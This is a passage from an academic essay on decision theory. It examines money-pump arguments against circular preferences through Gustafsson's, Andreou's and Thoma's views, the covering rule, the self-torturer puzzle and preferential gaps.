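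In a passage of *Choosing Well* that Thoma quotes, Andreou proposes a principle based on this difference. Under this principle, it is irrational for an agent to end up with Y, whether by one choice or several, if Y differs from some alternative X in only one respect, which she cares about, and she prefers X in that respect. This rules out A⁻ because of the missing money. It doesn't rule out A, B or C, since any two of these contracts differ in both rank and pay. So someone can accept the principle and still think that circular preferences can be rational.

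Andreou does so herself. On her account, the professor may keep her circular preferences but must not always act on them. In the Upfront Money Pump, she could refuse to pay the $20 and then accept B, even though she prefers A⁻ to B. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice, so he concludes that she must give up the circular preferences. Both agree that the professor should not end up with A⁻. If they are right, her preference for A over A⁻ is enough to show a loss, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in her preferences or in her habit of acting on each of them as it comes up.

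### Offers that never end

Gustafsson's test for a fault is narrower than Andreou's. It requires both that the agent ended up with X⁻ when she could have had X and that she could have kept X by walking away. He adds the second condition because he thinks the test would otherwise count some plainly rational agents as irrational.

Suppose that somebody who cares only about money receives an endless series of offers. She gains $1 from each offer she accepts, and she can refuse any offer and leave with what she has gained. But if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay $1 as well. The offers could come faster and faster, so that the whole series ends within a minute. This is Gustafsson's Infinite Money Pump with particular sums filled in.

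| What she does | Her gain | What she could have had |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first offer | $0 | $1 or any larger whole sum |
| Refuses the sixth offer | $5 | $6 or any larger whole sum |
| Refuses the millionth offer | $999,999 | $1,000,000 or any larger whole sum |
| Never refuses | −$1 | $0 or any whole sum above it |

There is nothing wrong with the agent's preferences, since the sums of money are themselves a value assignment. But whatever she does, she could have had something she prefers. If that were a sign of irrational preferences, it would be irrational to prefer more money to less. Andreou's principle has the same difficulty, because having $5 is just like having $6 except for being a dollar poorer. By Gustafsson's test, the agent goes wrong only if she never refuses, since then she has paid $1 when she could have kept what she had.

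Gustafsson gives a short proof that rationality can't require an agent with orderly preferences to make that mistake by accepting every offer, even though accepting one more always looks better than stopping. If it did, she could predict at the first offer that she would accept every later one and lose $1. She would then be choosing between losing $1 and leaving with nothing gained or lost, so accepting would be irrational. With a slightly more cautious form of backward induction, he also shows that accepting them all can't even be permissible.

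He does not endorse a general rule that she should end such a series at the first opportunity. If she followed that rule, someone could begin by asking her for 50 cents to go away, and she would pay. He tentatively advises her to refuse to pay and then to refuse the first real offer too, leaving with what she brought. He argues that any reason for stopping at $5 would be arbitrary, and that she would no longer find it compelling once she got there. This advice is hard to accept, since someone who stops arbitrarily at $5 has done better by her own lights than someone who leaves with only what she brought. But the endless offers are a problem for the looser test whether or not his advice is right.

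They also show that the pairwise standard can go wrong even without a cycle. An agent with consistent preferences can fail it whatever she does, because none of her options is best.

### Does it matter where the agent began?

Gustafsson gives special weight to the agent's starting point by making so much depend on what she could have kept. An older scheme of Rabinowicz's, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe in a footnote, makes that weight easier to see. Suppose again that the professor starts with A. This time, the dean offers to swap A for B, then B for C, and then C for A with a $20 bonus. The offers end as soon as she refuses one. She would refuse the last swap, because a $20 bonus doesn't make up for $1,000 in salary. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers to keep B. Accepting the first would then leave her with B, so she keeps A, which she prefers.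 She leaves with A, although she could have had A and $20 more by accepting every swap.

In the Upfront Money Pump, she ended up with $20 less than she could have had. Here she is $20 short again. In both cases, her circular preferences keep her from reaching the better of two outcomes that differ only in money, and she prefers the one with the extra $20. Yet by Gustafsson's test, she goes wrong only in the Upfront Money Pump, because only there did she start with the better outcome.

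Gustafsson defends the distinction by saying that "giving exploiters a free lunch" seems worrying in a way that missing a benefit does not. He makes a similar point about John Cantwell's scheme, in which an agent with cyclic preferences always ends up paying for something she could have had for free, but not necessarily for what she had at first. She might start with A and end up paying a small amount for C, and she may well prefer that outcome to keeping A. The exploiter might also have to give up something valuable to get the payment. Gustafsson thinks this scheme looks less profitable for the exploiter and less irrational for the agent.

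The dean's profit seems irrelevant to whether the agent has done worse by her own lights unless she cares about it, though she might well resent being exploited. Losing $20 and missing out on $20 leave her equally far below what she could have had. Her starting point affects how she values the outcome only if it matters to her.

Thoma quotes a more general objection from Andreou to treating the starting point as special. Her example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who prefers each small increase in pain because it brings more money, but would rather be back at the beginning than at the highest setting. Most people would agree that he may rationally stop somewhere in between, even though he prefers another available setting. Once we allow him to end up with something he likes less than another available setting, Andreou says, it seems ad hoc to forbid him to end up with something he likes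 less than what he started with.

Part of this complaint does not apply to Gustafsson. He forbids the agent to move from her starting point to a souring of it, but he does not forbid every move to something she likes less. His principle allows the professor to start with B and end up with C, though she prefers B. The endless offers also give him an independent reason for not treating every shortfall as a fault. And because of Preferential Invulnerability, he needs only one situation in which her preferences force her to do something irrational, so he can excuse her for missing the bonus as long as she is at fault in the Upfront Money Pump.

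But the endless offers don't show that we should judge a loss by the agent's starting point. They are a problem for Andreou's principle because every sum the agent could leave with is a dollar less than another. One could avoid this by restricting the principle to say that an agent should not end up with a souring of X if X is available and is not itself a souring of anything else available. By this test, the professor goes wrong both when she pays the $20 and when she misses the bonus, wherever she began. The agent with the endless offers is allowed to stop at $5, because there is no largest sum.

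The restricted principle also has a gap. If she accepts all the offers and loses $1, every sum she could have had instead is a dollar short of another, so the principle gives no grounds for criticising her. Gustafsson's does, because she could have walked away without losing anything. His principle covers a clear mistake that the restricted one leaves out, although the restricted one does cover the missed bonus. The gap disappears when the number of options is finite, because any souring is then a souring of some available option that is not itself a souring of another. In the professor's case, at least, an advocate can say that A⁻ is a loss without mentioning which contract she held first.

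## Can the agent escape the charge by caring how it reached the outcome?

The comparison between A and A⁻ assumes that the professor cares only about rank and money. But people often care how they got something. She might enjoy haggling with the dean, or she might find it humiliating to pay for a contract she could have kept for free. Either attitude would change what she is comparing, and perhaps whether she has lost anything.

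### Paying for the ride

People pay to ride a merry-go-round although it leaves them where they got on. They have less money afterwards, but nobody thinks they have done worse by their own lights, since they wanted the ride. The professor might feel the same way about swapping contracts. Suppose she cares about the whole history of her dealings with the dean, and likes swapping so much that rank and pay hardly matter. In the original scheme, with its $20 fee for each swap, she could then have this value assignment:

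| What she does | Contract she ends with | Fees | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every swap | A | $0 | 1 |
| Stops after one swap | C | $20 | 2 |
| Stops after two swaps | B | $40 | 3 |
| Makes all three swaps | A | $60 | 4 |

Of the four histories, she most prefers the one in which she pays $60 and gets her first contract back, and her preferences among the histories don't form a circle. Someone who wants to travel forever from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago is in a similar position. The trips may be wasteful, but she takes them because she likes to keep moving, not because she prefers each city to the last.

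Gustafsson can accept all this. He defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so the enjoyable swaps belong in the description of what she ends up with. Once we include them, her first contract with $60 less is no longer a souring of A, because the swaps count in its favour, and her preferences only appear to be cyclic.

Liking swaps helps less in the Upfront Money Pump, where the dean begins by asking for $20 in return for nothing. But the professor might refuse to pay because she minds being exploited, a possibility Frederic Schick raised. She may prefer A⁻ to B in general and still prefer B to what Gustafsson writes as A⁻-when-you-could-have-kept-A. She then turns down the first offer, accepts the second, and leaves with B and all her money, even though her preferences among the three contracts are still cyclic.

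### Which preference should give way?

In an online exchange about money pumps, one writer observed that being pumped seems bad only because the agent also prefers not to pay to end up where it started. The pump shows that this preference conflicts with the cyclic ones, so "something has to go", but it doesn't show which the agent should give up. The agent could say that its cyclic preferences matter more to it and give up the preference against paying.

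The writer who replied imagined an agent with circular preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. In a room with all three, it might walk from one to the next forever, wasting its time and energy even though no one is exploiting it. But the writer conceded that calling this a waste begs the question, because the agent could always come to enjoy losing its resources, "transmuting a 'leak' into an 'expenditure'".

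Gustafsson's argument doesn't rank the two preferences. He uses his principle of Preferential Invulnerability to condemn combinations of preferences, and the combination here includes preferring A to A⁻. He writes that when agents avoid exploitation by changing their preferences, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", since the preferences they started with still seem irrational. That is a fair verdict on the whole set, but it doesn't show which preference the agent should drop.

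The professor has some reason to keep her preference for money. It isn't part of the circle, so if she dropped it, the dean could still exploit her through anything else she cares about, for example by asking her to spend an afternoon marking exams. Reversing one of her three preferences among contracts would protect her from all such exploitation.

Her circle also depends on money. She prefers C to A only because C pays $1,000 more, so if she stopped caring about money altogether, she would prefer A and the circle would disappear. To keep the circle, she has to care about $20 of salary but not about $20 in fees, and it is hard to see what the difference would be. The coffee drinker's circle involves only sugar and taste, so it would remain even if the drinker stopped caring about money.

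A determined agent could reject these reasons. Someone who valued her cyclic preferences above everything else might stop caring about money, then time, then comfort, until she had nothing to lose by trading around the cycle. But she must really have stopped caring. If the professor minds losing the $60 when she pays it, she can't undo the loss by deciding the next day that it was the price of an entertaining afternoon. Gustafsson mentions an experimental finding that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously, which suggests that most people still mind the losses.

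### Splitting outcomes without limit

The escape becomes too easy if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like. Suppose we label each contract in the professor's three preferences with the alternative to it, which turns three options into six. She prefers A-when-the-alternative-is-B to B-when-the-alternative-is-A, and likewise for her other two preferences. No option appears in more than one comparison, so the comparisons can't form a circle. We can give the preferred option in each pair the number 2 and the other the number 1. This works for any preferences between pairs of options, however inconsistent they looked before.

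A similar trick works for behaviour. Whatever an agent does, an observer can assign 1 to the resulting history and 0 to every other, and conclude that the agent got exactly what it wanted. The observer could say this even of a professor with consistent preferences who hands the dean $20 by mistake. The professor would say that she had done worse by her own lights, and she would surely be right. So this is a poor defence of inconsistent agents, since it would show that nobody can ever do worse by their own lights. Gustafsson draws the corresponding conclusion about rationality, that without some restriction on how we divide outcomes, a ban on cyclic preferences would be compatible with any sequence of choices.

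But some finer descriptions are clearly legitimate. In an example of Mark Machina's, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. If we described outcomes only by who got the treat, this new preference would be puzzling. Gustafsson thinks the mother cares about fairness, so that Abigail getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. He therefore needs a limit on such descriptions that allows this distinction but doesn't let the professor escape the charge.

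### Home, Rome and the mountains

John Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's slightly different rule, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The rules differ only if rationality sometimes requires a preferential gap, in which one neither prefers either outcome nor is indifferent between them. Suppose the Venus de Milo and *Don Giovanni* are so unlike that rationality requires such a gap. Broome's rule would then absurdly count seeing the statue and hearing the opera as the same outcome, while Gustafsson's would count them as different.

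Gustafsson's rule may also seem to merge too many outcomes. If rationality requires the coffee drinker to be indifferent between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. One lump would then be the same outcome as three, even though they taste different. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because three lumps taste different from one but not from two.

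Both rules let Broome's Maurice escape his circular preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering. Staying at home is cowardly only when he could be in the mountains, so "home" covers two outcomes. Maurice can rank home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home as a coward last. His three preferences all fit this ranking, so they are not circular. The rules allow the distinction because it is surely rational to care about being a coward.

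Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. His preferences then form a circle, but an exploiter seems unable to use it. Nobody can offer him a choice between those two options, because if mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the only alternative. Applying his principle, Gustafsson thinks Maurice may rationally care about cowardice but not about the bare fact that Rome was the alternative. Home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome is then the same outcome as home without cowardice, so someone could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering. They might do so just after he returns from a dangerous climb, when nobody, including Maurice, would think him a coward for staying home. If he still prefers the mountains, an exploiter can use the circle.

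### Who decides what the agent may care about?

Gustafsson has to show that the professor's concerns are unlike Maurice's fear of cowardice, or she can escape the charge as Maurice does. Suppose she has resolved to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump and cares about keeping her resolution. At the third offer she has to choose between A and C. She prefers C to A, and she already did when she made the resolution. Gustafsson thinks that merely having made it gives her no reason to keep it.

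He says much the same about a wish not to be pumped. Suppose she has reached contract B in the original scheme, and the dean offers her A⁻. She might refuse because she once had A for free. But she can no longer get A back for free, so its loss is a sunk cost, like the money spent on a theatre ticket when one would rather stay in. Robert Nozick objected to the view that people should ignore sunk costs, but Gustafsson cites a rebuttal.

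The Upfront Money Pump is a harder case for Gustafsson, because the professor still has A when the dean asks for $20. Gustafsson argues that if she refused to pay, the dean could no longer pump her, so her ordinary preferences would apply and she would swap A for B. She can foresee this, so she should regard A as already lost.

This reply is in tension with the charge against her. Gustafsson criticises her preferences because they make her pay for something she could have kept, but he also tells her not to mind losing it, because she can't rationally keep it. He can say that only her circular preferences stop her from rationally keeping A, and that the problem with being pumped is losing money for nothing, so she has nothing further to mind. Still, a professor who refuses to pay because she could have kept A for free seems to object to the same thing he does.

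Gustafsson's restriction on what the agent may care about also needs a justification. He acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory, which would leave her free to care about anything. He is more permissive about money, since he finds nothing irrational in the hermit who doesn't mind losing $60. Many people resent being exploited, and they aren't obviously less rational than the hermit.

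Broome thinks some such restriction is unavoidable. He argues that the position of moderate followers of David Hume is unstable. They hold that reason can require preferences to be consistent with one another but can't condemn any preference taken alone. Unless some differences are not worth caring about, describing the outcomes more finely can make any preferences consistent, so the requirement excludes nothing. But to say that a difference is not worth caring about is to condemn a preference taken alone.

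A Humean can reply that we test preferences for consistency only after describing the outcomes, and we assume that the description includes everything that matters to the agent. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" leave out nothing that matters to Maurice, his preferences are cyclic. If cowardice also matters to him, there are four outcomes and no cycle. Only one of these descriptions can be right, and which one depends on what matters to Maurice. Decision theory doesn't have to settle it.

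This reply seems good enough for deciding whether an agent has done worse by its own lights. For that question, we can distinguish outcomes wherever the agent cares about the difference, whether or not it ought to. This still limits which distinctions we can draw, because agents don't care about most of the differences an observer could invent. If the professor would rather have B than pay to keep A, then taking B isn't a loss compared with A⁻, whatever Gustafsson thinks of her reasons. But if she cares only about rank and money, A⁻ is worse for her than A.

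Gustafsson wants to defend the stronger claim that cyclic preferences are irrational for everyone. To do so, he needs a judgement about what people may care about, because otherwise an agent who hated being money-pumped could keep her cyclic preferences and never pay.

### Tickets for a shirt

In another online discussion, one participant argued that preferences are, strictly speaking, about complete histories of the world, so an agent that pays to go round in a circle forever may like that history. The original poster objected that nobody ever chooses between complete histories, and that hardly anyone has ready preferences about them. If consistency concerned only complete histories, an agent could want completely different things from one moment to the next without being inconsistent, and arguments such as the money pump would make no sense.

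The participant replied that people are indifferent to nearly all the details of a history, so we can group histories by the few things that matter to them. Someone might prefer to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pay $1 to change shirts every Saturday and every Monday. She spends $2 a week and keeps returning to the same shirt, but nobody is exploiting her, because she gets the shirt she wants each day and her preferences about whole weeks are consistent.

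Now suppose that on weekdays she prefers red to green, yellow to red, and green to yellow. She has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. She trades it for a yellow ticket, trades that for a green one, and then trades the green ticket and $1 to get the red one back. On Monday she wears the red shirt she would have worn anyway, but she has a dollar less. If she cares only about which shirt she wears on which day and how much money she has, this history is worse for her than the one in which she never traded.

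The tickets matter because the ticket holder makes all her trades before Monday. The traveller spends time in each city, and the person who changes shirts every weekend wears both shirts, so each gets something along the way. The ticket holder never wears the yellow shirt or the green one, so she gets only the trading itself for her dollar.

The ticket holder might enjoy the trading. To find out, we could offer her a choice at the start between the red shirt with no trades and the red shirt with three trades and a dollar less. If she enjoys trading enough to pay a dollar for it, she will choose the trades. But if she would rather skip them and keep her dollar, she has lost something she cares about, even though her preferences are about whole histories.

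## Can preferences single out a loss when every option is beaten by another?

The professor prefers A to A⁻, but she also prefers C to A. A defender of her preferences can ask why the first preference should count as evidence of a loss when the second does not. This is hard to answer by comparing two options at a time, because for every option there is another she prefers. But if we compare all four options with one another, A⁻ comes out worst.

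She prefers C to A, so we assume that she also prefers C to A with $20 less. In the table, one option "beats" another if she prefers it to the other.

| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, A⁻ | C |
| B | C | A, A⁻ |
| C | A, A⁻ | B |
| A⁻ | B | A, C |

### Three rules for choosing

Suppose she could choose directly among the four options. Under what Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, she may choose an option only if no available option beats it. Every option in the table is beaten by another, so the rule forbids all four and does not single out A⁻.

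Thoma describes a more permissive rule, which Schwartz proposed in 1972. The agent may choose anything from a group of options if nothing outside the group beats anything inside it and no smaller group within it has the same feature. Here she prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A, so the souring has in effect only made her circle longer. If the group contains A, it must also contain C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A⁻, which beats B. Starting from any other option leads to the same four, so the rule permits everything, including A⁻.

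The third rule, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, comes from Miller's work on voting in 1980. An option X is covered if some available Y beats X and also beats every option that X beats. The rule forbids covered options and permits all others. A beats A⁻, and it also beats B, the only thing A⁻ beats, so A covers A⁻. Nothing covers the other three:

- C beats A, but A beats B and C does not.
- A and A⁻ both beat B, but B beats C and neither of them does.
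- B beats C, but C beats A and B does not.

She may therefore choose A, B or C, but not A⁻.

So A⁻ can count as a loss by her own preferences even though she has no value assignment. She fails the pairwise standard whatever she chooses, but she can easily avoid a covered option.

The rule also suggests an answer to Grace's question about why an agent should rely on the direct comparison between A and A⁻ instead of the steps that lead from one to the other. C beats A but does worse than A against B, so A and C each have an advantage over the other. A⁻ has no advantage over A, because A beats it and does at least as well against every other option.

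Covering can't form a cycle, even when preferences do. If Y covers X and Z covers Y, then Z beats everything Y beats, which includes X and everything X beats. So Z covers X. If covering formed a cycle, some option would therefore cover itself and so beat itself, which is impossible. So any finite set has at least one uncovered option.

This measure also does not depend on which contract she held first. In the scheme where she kept A and missed a $20 bonus, A with the bonus covers plain A, so she did worse by this measure there too.

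But Schwartz's rule permits A⁻ given the same preferences, and the agent's preferences don't determine which rule to apply to them. Thoma argues for the third rule on the grounds that there is no reason to choose a covered option when an option that covers it is available. This principle seems modest and doesn't rely on any outside measure of value, but an agent could reject it without contradicting any of her preferences.

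### Judging the whole series

The rule protects the professor only if she applies it to everything she could end up with over the whole series of offers. Gustafsson shows that she can still lose money if she applies it afresh at each offer. In the simple scheme, the dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B. She might at first plan to end up with B, which the rule permits, and so make the first two swaps. Only B and A⁻ are then left, since she can no longer get A, which covered A⁻. Because she prefers A⁻ to B, the rule now permits A⁻ and forbids B, so she makes the third swap and pays.

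Thoma therefore suggests that an agent should not foreseeably end up with an option that something else in the whole series covers. To comply, the professor has to refuse the last swap and keep B, although she prefers A⁻. Thoma thinks this is no more problematic than what the rule already requires in a single choice, where anyone who follows it in choosing among all four contracts will pick one while preferring another. But in that single choice she can't avoid picking a beaten option, whereas at the last swap, with only B and A⁻ available, she could take the one she prefers.

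Gustafsson denies that resolving to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump gives the professor a reason to keep A at the third offer. He thinks it doesn't help that the plan would save her from paying for A, because by then A⁻ is no longer available and the alternative is C, which she prefers to A.

This is a good objection to that plan, but Thoma's proposal requires less. A, B and C are all uncovered, so once the professor has refused to pay the $20, she may do as she likes. She has to act against her preferences only at the first offer, while A is still on the desk. The objection is stronger against the simple scheme, where she has to turn down A⁻ because of a contract she gave up two swaps ago.

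Under a milder policy, self-regulation, the agent avoids, where she can, any choice that might lead by permissible steps to an outcome she would not have picked from the full set. In the Upfront Money Pump, a self-regulating professor refuses to pay and takes B. Gustafsson answers that his proof that refusing is irrational also applies to her. He also designs a scheme that self-regulation does not stop. With specific sums filled in, it works as follows.

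The professor is about to draw one of the three contracts by lot, with an equal chance of each. The dean offers to leave her alone if she pays him $20 now. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to replace her contract with the one she prefers to it. She knows that she would accept. Refusing now therefore gives her an equal chance of each contract with $40 less, and paying now gives her the same chances with $20 less. She would choose neither from the full set of options, which also includes the draw without any payment. She can't avoid both through self-regulation, so she pays the $20. To keep all her money, she would have to refuse the second offer too, against her preference. It seems that an agent who wants to keep both her circular preferences and her money must sometimes be willing to choose against her preferences.

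### Only one moment at a time

Many decision theorists reject any basic requirement on a whole series of choices. *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes synchronic requirements, which concern how things ought to be at a time, from diachronic ones, which concern how they ought to be across time. In *Time-slice rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that the basic requirements are all synchronic. For example, he would replace the usual rule for revising beliefs over time with a rule about what to believe now, given one's current evidence. Podgorski (2016), who argues against Hedden, quotes him as saying that "the locus of rationality, so to speak, is the time-slice", meaning the person at a single moment.

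Suppose a colleague with the professor's preferences received contract B this morning and has had no other offers. If the dean offers her A⁻, Thoma's rule lets her accept, because A was never available to her. The professor also holds B and faces the same offer, but the rule requires her to refuse, because an hour ago she could have kept A. Hedden treats a person's past and present selves much like two different people, and on that view it is hard to see why the professor's earlier options should bind her now.

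DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies the view to sure losses. Even if an earlier and a later self have the same values, the later self has no duty to avoid a loss that arises only from their combined choices. The earlier self may still refuse a tempting offer because it predicts that the later self will choose badly.

Gustafsson similarly argues that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are not at fault, a series of choices can be irrational only if some choice in it is. Nobody can make a whole series of choices at once, so a requirement couldn't guide anyone if no single choice violated it. Thoma's rule can meet this demand by classing the last swap as irrational, but only by referring back to A, and Hedden would object to that.

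Perhaps the past can matter because it is part of what the agent is doing now. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, observes that what people are doing at a moment usually extends beyond that moment. Someone who turns on the oven to bake a cake is already making one, even if the kitchen burns down soon afterwards. Similarly, someone may be frittering away her life right now, although nothing she completes in this moment is irrational. On this view, the professor at the last offer is in the course of paying for a contract she already had, and her colleague is not.

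This kind of reply works best when the agent's preferences stay the same. *Maximization and Temptation*, a chapter of Thoma's thesis, discusses someone who wants to watch only one episode of a series but knows that after the first she will want a second. She ranks the possible evenings differently before and after the first episode, so neither ranking gives a constant standard for judging her choices. The professor avoids this problem because she prefers A to A⁻ throughout.

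For the same reason, the dispute about time-slices matters less to whether the professor suffers a loss than to whether she is irrational. Hedden can deny that she should have refused the last swap and still agree that, by a standard she accepted at every moment, she ended up with less than she could have had. DiGiovanni also calls such an outcome a loss.

### The man with the dial

In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, the circle is much longer. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, presents a version from Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* in which a man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 (no pain) to 1,000 (excruciating pain). Once a week, he can compare all the settings and then move up by one to receive $10,000. He can never permanently return to a lower setting.

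He can't confidently tell neighbouring settings apart by how they feel, so he prefers each setting to the one below it. But he prefers 0 to 1,000, even though he would have $10 million at 1,000. The Maximization Rule therefore forbids every setting. Schwartz's rule permits all of them, including 1,000, because each setting loses to the next and the last loses to the first.

In a passage Thoma quotes, Andreou writes that if the man had only the preferences Quinn describes, and these were rational, "there would be no way to show that it is irrational" to end up at 1,000. She concludes that rationality must also depend on judgements that place whole options in categories such as "terrible", "good" or "great".

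These categories can be ranked without a cycle. The man might find the low settings bad or satisfactory, the middle ones good or great, and the highest ones terrible. On Andreou's account, when every option is beaten by another, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. So he should stop at a great setting, although he will prefer the next one up.

She rejects the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's suggestion that an acceptable option only has to be good enough. If 0 is satisfactory and 20 is great, stopping at 0 seems like a mistake. And if every available option is either bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable.

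The boundaries between categories are vague. No single step takes the man from a clearly good setting to a clearly worse one, since he would presumably refuse such a step. Like Thoma, Andreou therefore has to judge the man's choices as a series.

### Principle P

Categories don't help the professor if she thinks all four contracts are great. For money pumps, Andreou relies instead on the principle discussed earlier, which she labels P. It forbids choosing an option that differs from another available one only by a single disadvantage. P rules out A⁻ without categories or comparisons with B and C.

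P is harder to apply to the self-torturer. Suppose neighbouring settings were exactly alike in pain, and the man cared only about pain and money. Then setting 0 would differ from setting 1 only in leaving him $10,000 poorer, so P would forbid it. P would also forbid 1 because of 2, and so on up to 999, leaving only 1,000. To avoid this, a defender of P has to say that each step adds a little pain even when the man can't feel the difference. This is plausible, since a thousand steps add up to agony. But it makes what P forbids depend on differences he can't detect.

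### Covering without categories

Thoma replies that preferences can do more to single out a loss than Andreou allows. If the man's preferences are sensible, a setting with little pain and a good deal of money covers any setting with torturous pain, meaning that he prefers it both to the torturous setting and to every setting that the torturous one beats.

Some invented numbers show how much this can rule out. Suppose the man can't feel any difference between settings ten or fewer apart, so he prefers the higher one for the money. Between settings further apart, he prefers whichever is closer to 300, or the higher one if they are equally close. His preferences still form a circle through all 1,001 settings. But 300 covers 1,000, because he prefers it and because 1,000 beats only the ten settings just below it, all of which 300 also beats. It covers 0 as well. Checking the remaining settings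 in the same way leaves exactly those from 295 to 315 uncovered. None of these is best, because for each one he prefers the next setting up.

The range of uncovered settings has exact limits because the numbers are exact. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post about putting off baking a cake to listen to the radio, Tenenbaum argues that a theory of instrumental rationality can't pick out a precise moment to stop. The covering rule doesn't need to pick one out, because if the man's comparisons between distant settings are vague, the range will have vague limits too.

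Andreou is right, though, about a man who has only the puzzle's preferences, which are for each setting over the one below it and for 0 over 1,000. Each setting then beats exactly one other, so no setting covers another and the rule permits 1,000. Thoma's reply depends on preferences between distant settings, such as 300 and 1,000. Most people would have many of these. Andreou might say that someone prefers 300 to 1,000 only because he finds 300 great and 1,000 terrible. That could be true, but the rule can use such preferences wherever they come from.

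Thoma also looks for a case in which categories would reveal a mistake that covering does not. In such a case, an uncovered option would have to be in a lower category than another available option. Either the agent prefers, say, an okay option to a great one, or the okay option beats some third option that the great one does not. Thoma can think only of cases where the agent's preferences and categories don't fit together, which suggests that at least one of them is mistaken. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice*, also asks whether categories can play the role that Andreou gives them in the self-torturer's case.

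### Is there a best setting after all?

A defender of standard decision theory would reply, as Budolfson sets out, that we need neither categories nor covering. Each further $10,000 is worth less to the man than the one before, while each step in pain may be just as bad as the last. At first the money outweighs the extra pain, and eventually it doesn't, so one setting must be best. Once there, he should not prefer the next. Economists reason the same way about the best level of pollution. On this view, the great settings are just those near the top of an ordinary ranking.

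The numbers above may seem to fit this reply, since 300 is the best setting in that example. But Budolfson also describes a case that challenges the reply. Suppose someone starts at what she knows is the best setting and has a single chance to move up by one. She would get $10,000 for a seemingly insignificant increase in pain. She might rationally prefer the move even though it would leave her slightly worse off overall. If so, preferences can be both rational and circular even when one setting is best.

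The man has done badly at 1,000, because that setting is far down his underlying ranking of the settings if he has one, and many other settings still cover it if he doesn't.

Budolfson doubts that any of these theories would help someone actually wired to the device. Until the man has lived with the pain and the money, he can't know which settings are great. Budolfson advises him to keep going up until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then to stop. With the numbers above, 306 is the first setting at which he would prefer one he had left behind, and it is uncovered. Budolfson objects that Andreou's view lets the man stop at the lower end of the great range, before he could know that he was in it. One could object to stopping at 295 for the same reason. But this is an objection to the rules as advice, and we can use covering to tell whether someone has lost something even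 if they could not have used it to decide when to stop.

### Where covering gives no answer

Without A⁻, the professor has only A, B and C, and nothing covers any of them. C beats A, for example, but loses to B, which A beats. By this measure, she can't do worse whichever she picks. That is reasonable if those three preferences are all she has. But suppose she also thinks A is great and the others merely okay. Under Andreou's rule, she should take A. Thoma would say that someone who prefers an okay C to a great A has made a mistake somewhere, but the three preferences don't show where. The categories could help here, provided she has more reason to trust them than her preferences.

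The rule also fails when there are infinitely many options. In the endless series of offers, leaving with $6 covers leaving with $5, $7 covers $6, and so on. Every outcome is covered, so the rule, like the Maximization Rule, permits nothing.

Even with a finite set, A covers A⁻ only if A beats everything that A⁻ beats. This is usually true, because attaching a loss of money to an option rarely makes it beat something it didn't beat before. But suppose the professor values a full professorship more when she has paid for it, so that she prefers C to A but A⁻ to C. Then A⁻ beats both B and C, while A beats only B and A⁻. Nothing now covers A⁻, even though she still prefers A to A⁻. The rule is therefore least reliable for an agent whose preferences about money are also inconsistent.

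Finally, suppose she prefers A⁻ to A and her other preferences stay the same. Now A⁻ covers A, so under the rule she should not keep the $20. That would be right if she really wanted to be rid of the money, but it seems wrong if she cares about money as much as ever and has somehow formed the wrong preference. Thoma would apply the rule only to preferences that are not mistaken by the agent's own lights, but to tell which ones are mistaken, we need to know something about her besides her preferences.

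## What if the agent has gaps in its preferences, or several sets of values?

The professor has no value assignment because her preferences conflict. An agent can also lack one because it has no preference between some of its options. In an example adapted from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, a woman owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer offers to trade her long-lost wedding album for it. She doesn't prefer either one, and adding or taking away a dollar on one side wouldn't change that. She therefore has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

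No single value assignment fits her preferences. Such an assignment would have to give the egg and the album the same number. The egg with a dollar less would then get a lower number than the album, although she doesn't prefer the album to it. But two assignments can represent her preferences together, if she prefers one option to another exactly when both assignments give the first option a higher number.

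| Option | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| A: the egg | 10 | 5 |
| A⁻: the egg and a dollar less | 9 | 4 |
| B: the album | 5 | 10 |

Both assignments rank A above A⁻, so she prefers A to A⁻. They rank the album, B, differently relative to A and A⁻, so she has a preference gap between B and each of them.

Decision theorists often represent gaps in an agent's preferences with a set of expected utilities instead of just one. The standard theory requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau removes completeness from a well-known list of conditions and shows that the remaining conditions lead to such a set.

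By the unanimity standard, an agent has done worse if there is one available alternative that all of its value assignments rank above what it got. Suppose the woman could also have a painting that scores 8 on both assignments. The first ranks the egg above the painting and the second ranks the album above it, but no option ranks above the painting on both. She doesn't prefer any option to the painting, so it would be odd to call getting it a loss.

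This standard relies only on her own preferences. Although an observer made up the numbers, in any set of assignments that fits her preferences in this way, every assignment must put A above A⁻. She can always meet the standard, because an option at the top of one assignment can't be below another option on both.

### The same egg and a dollar less

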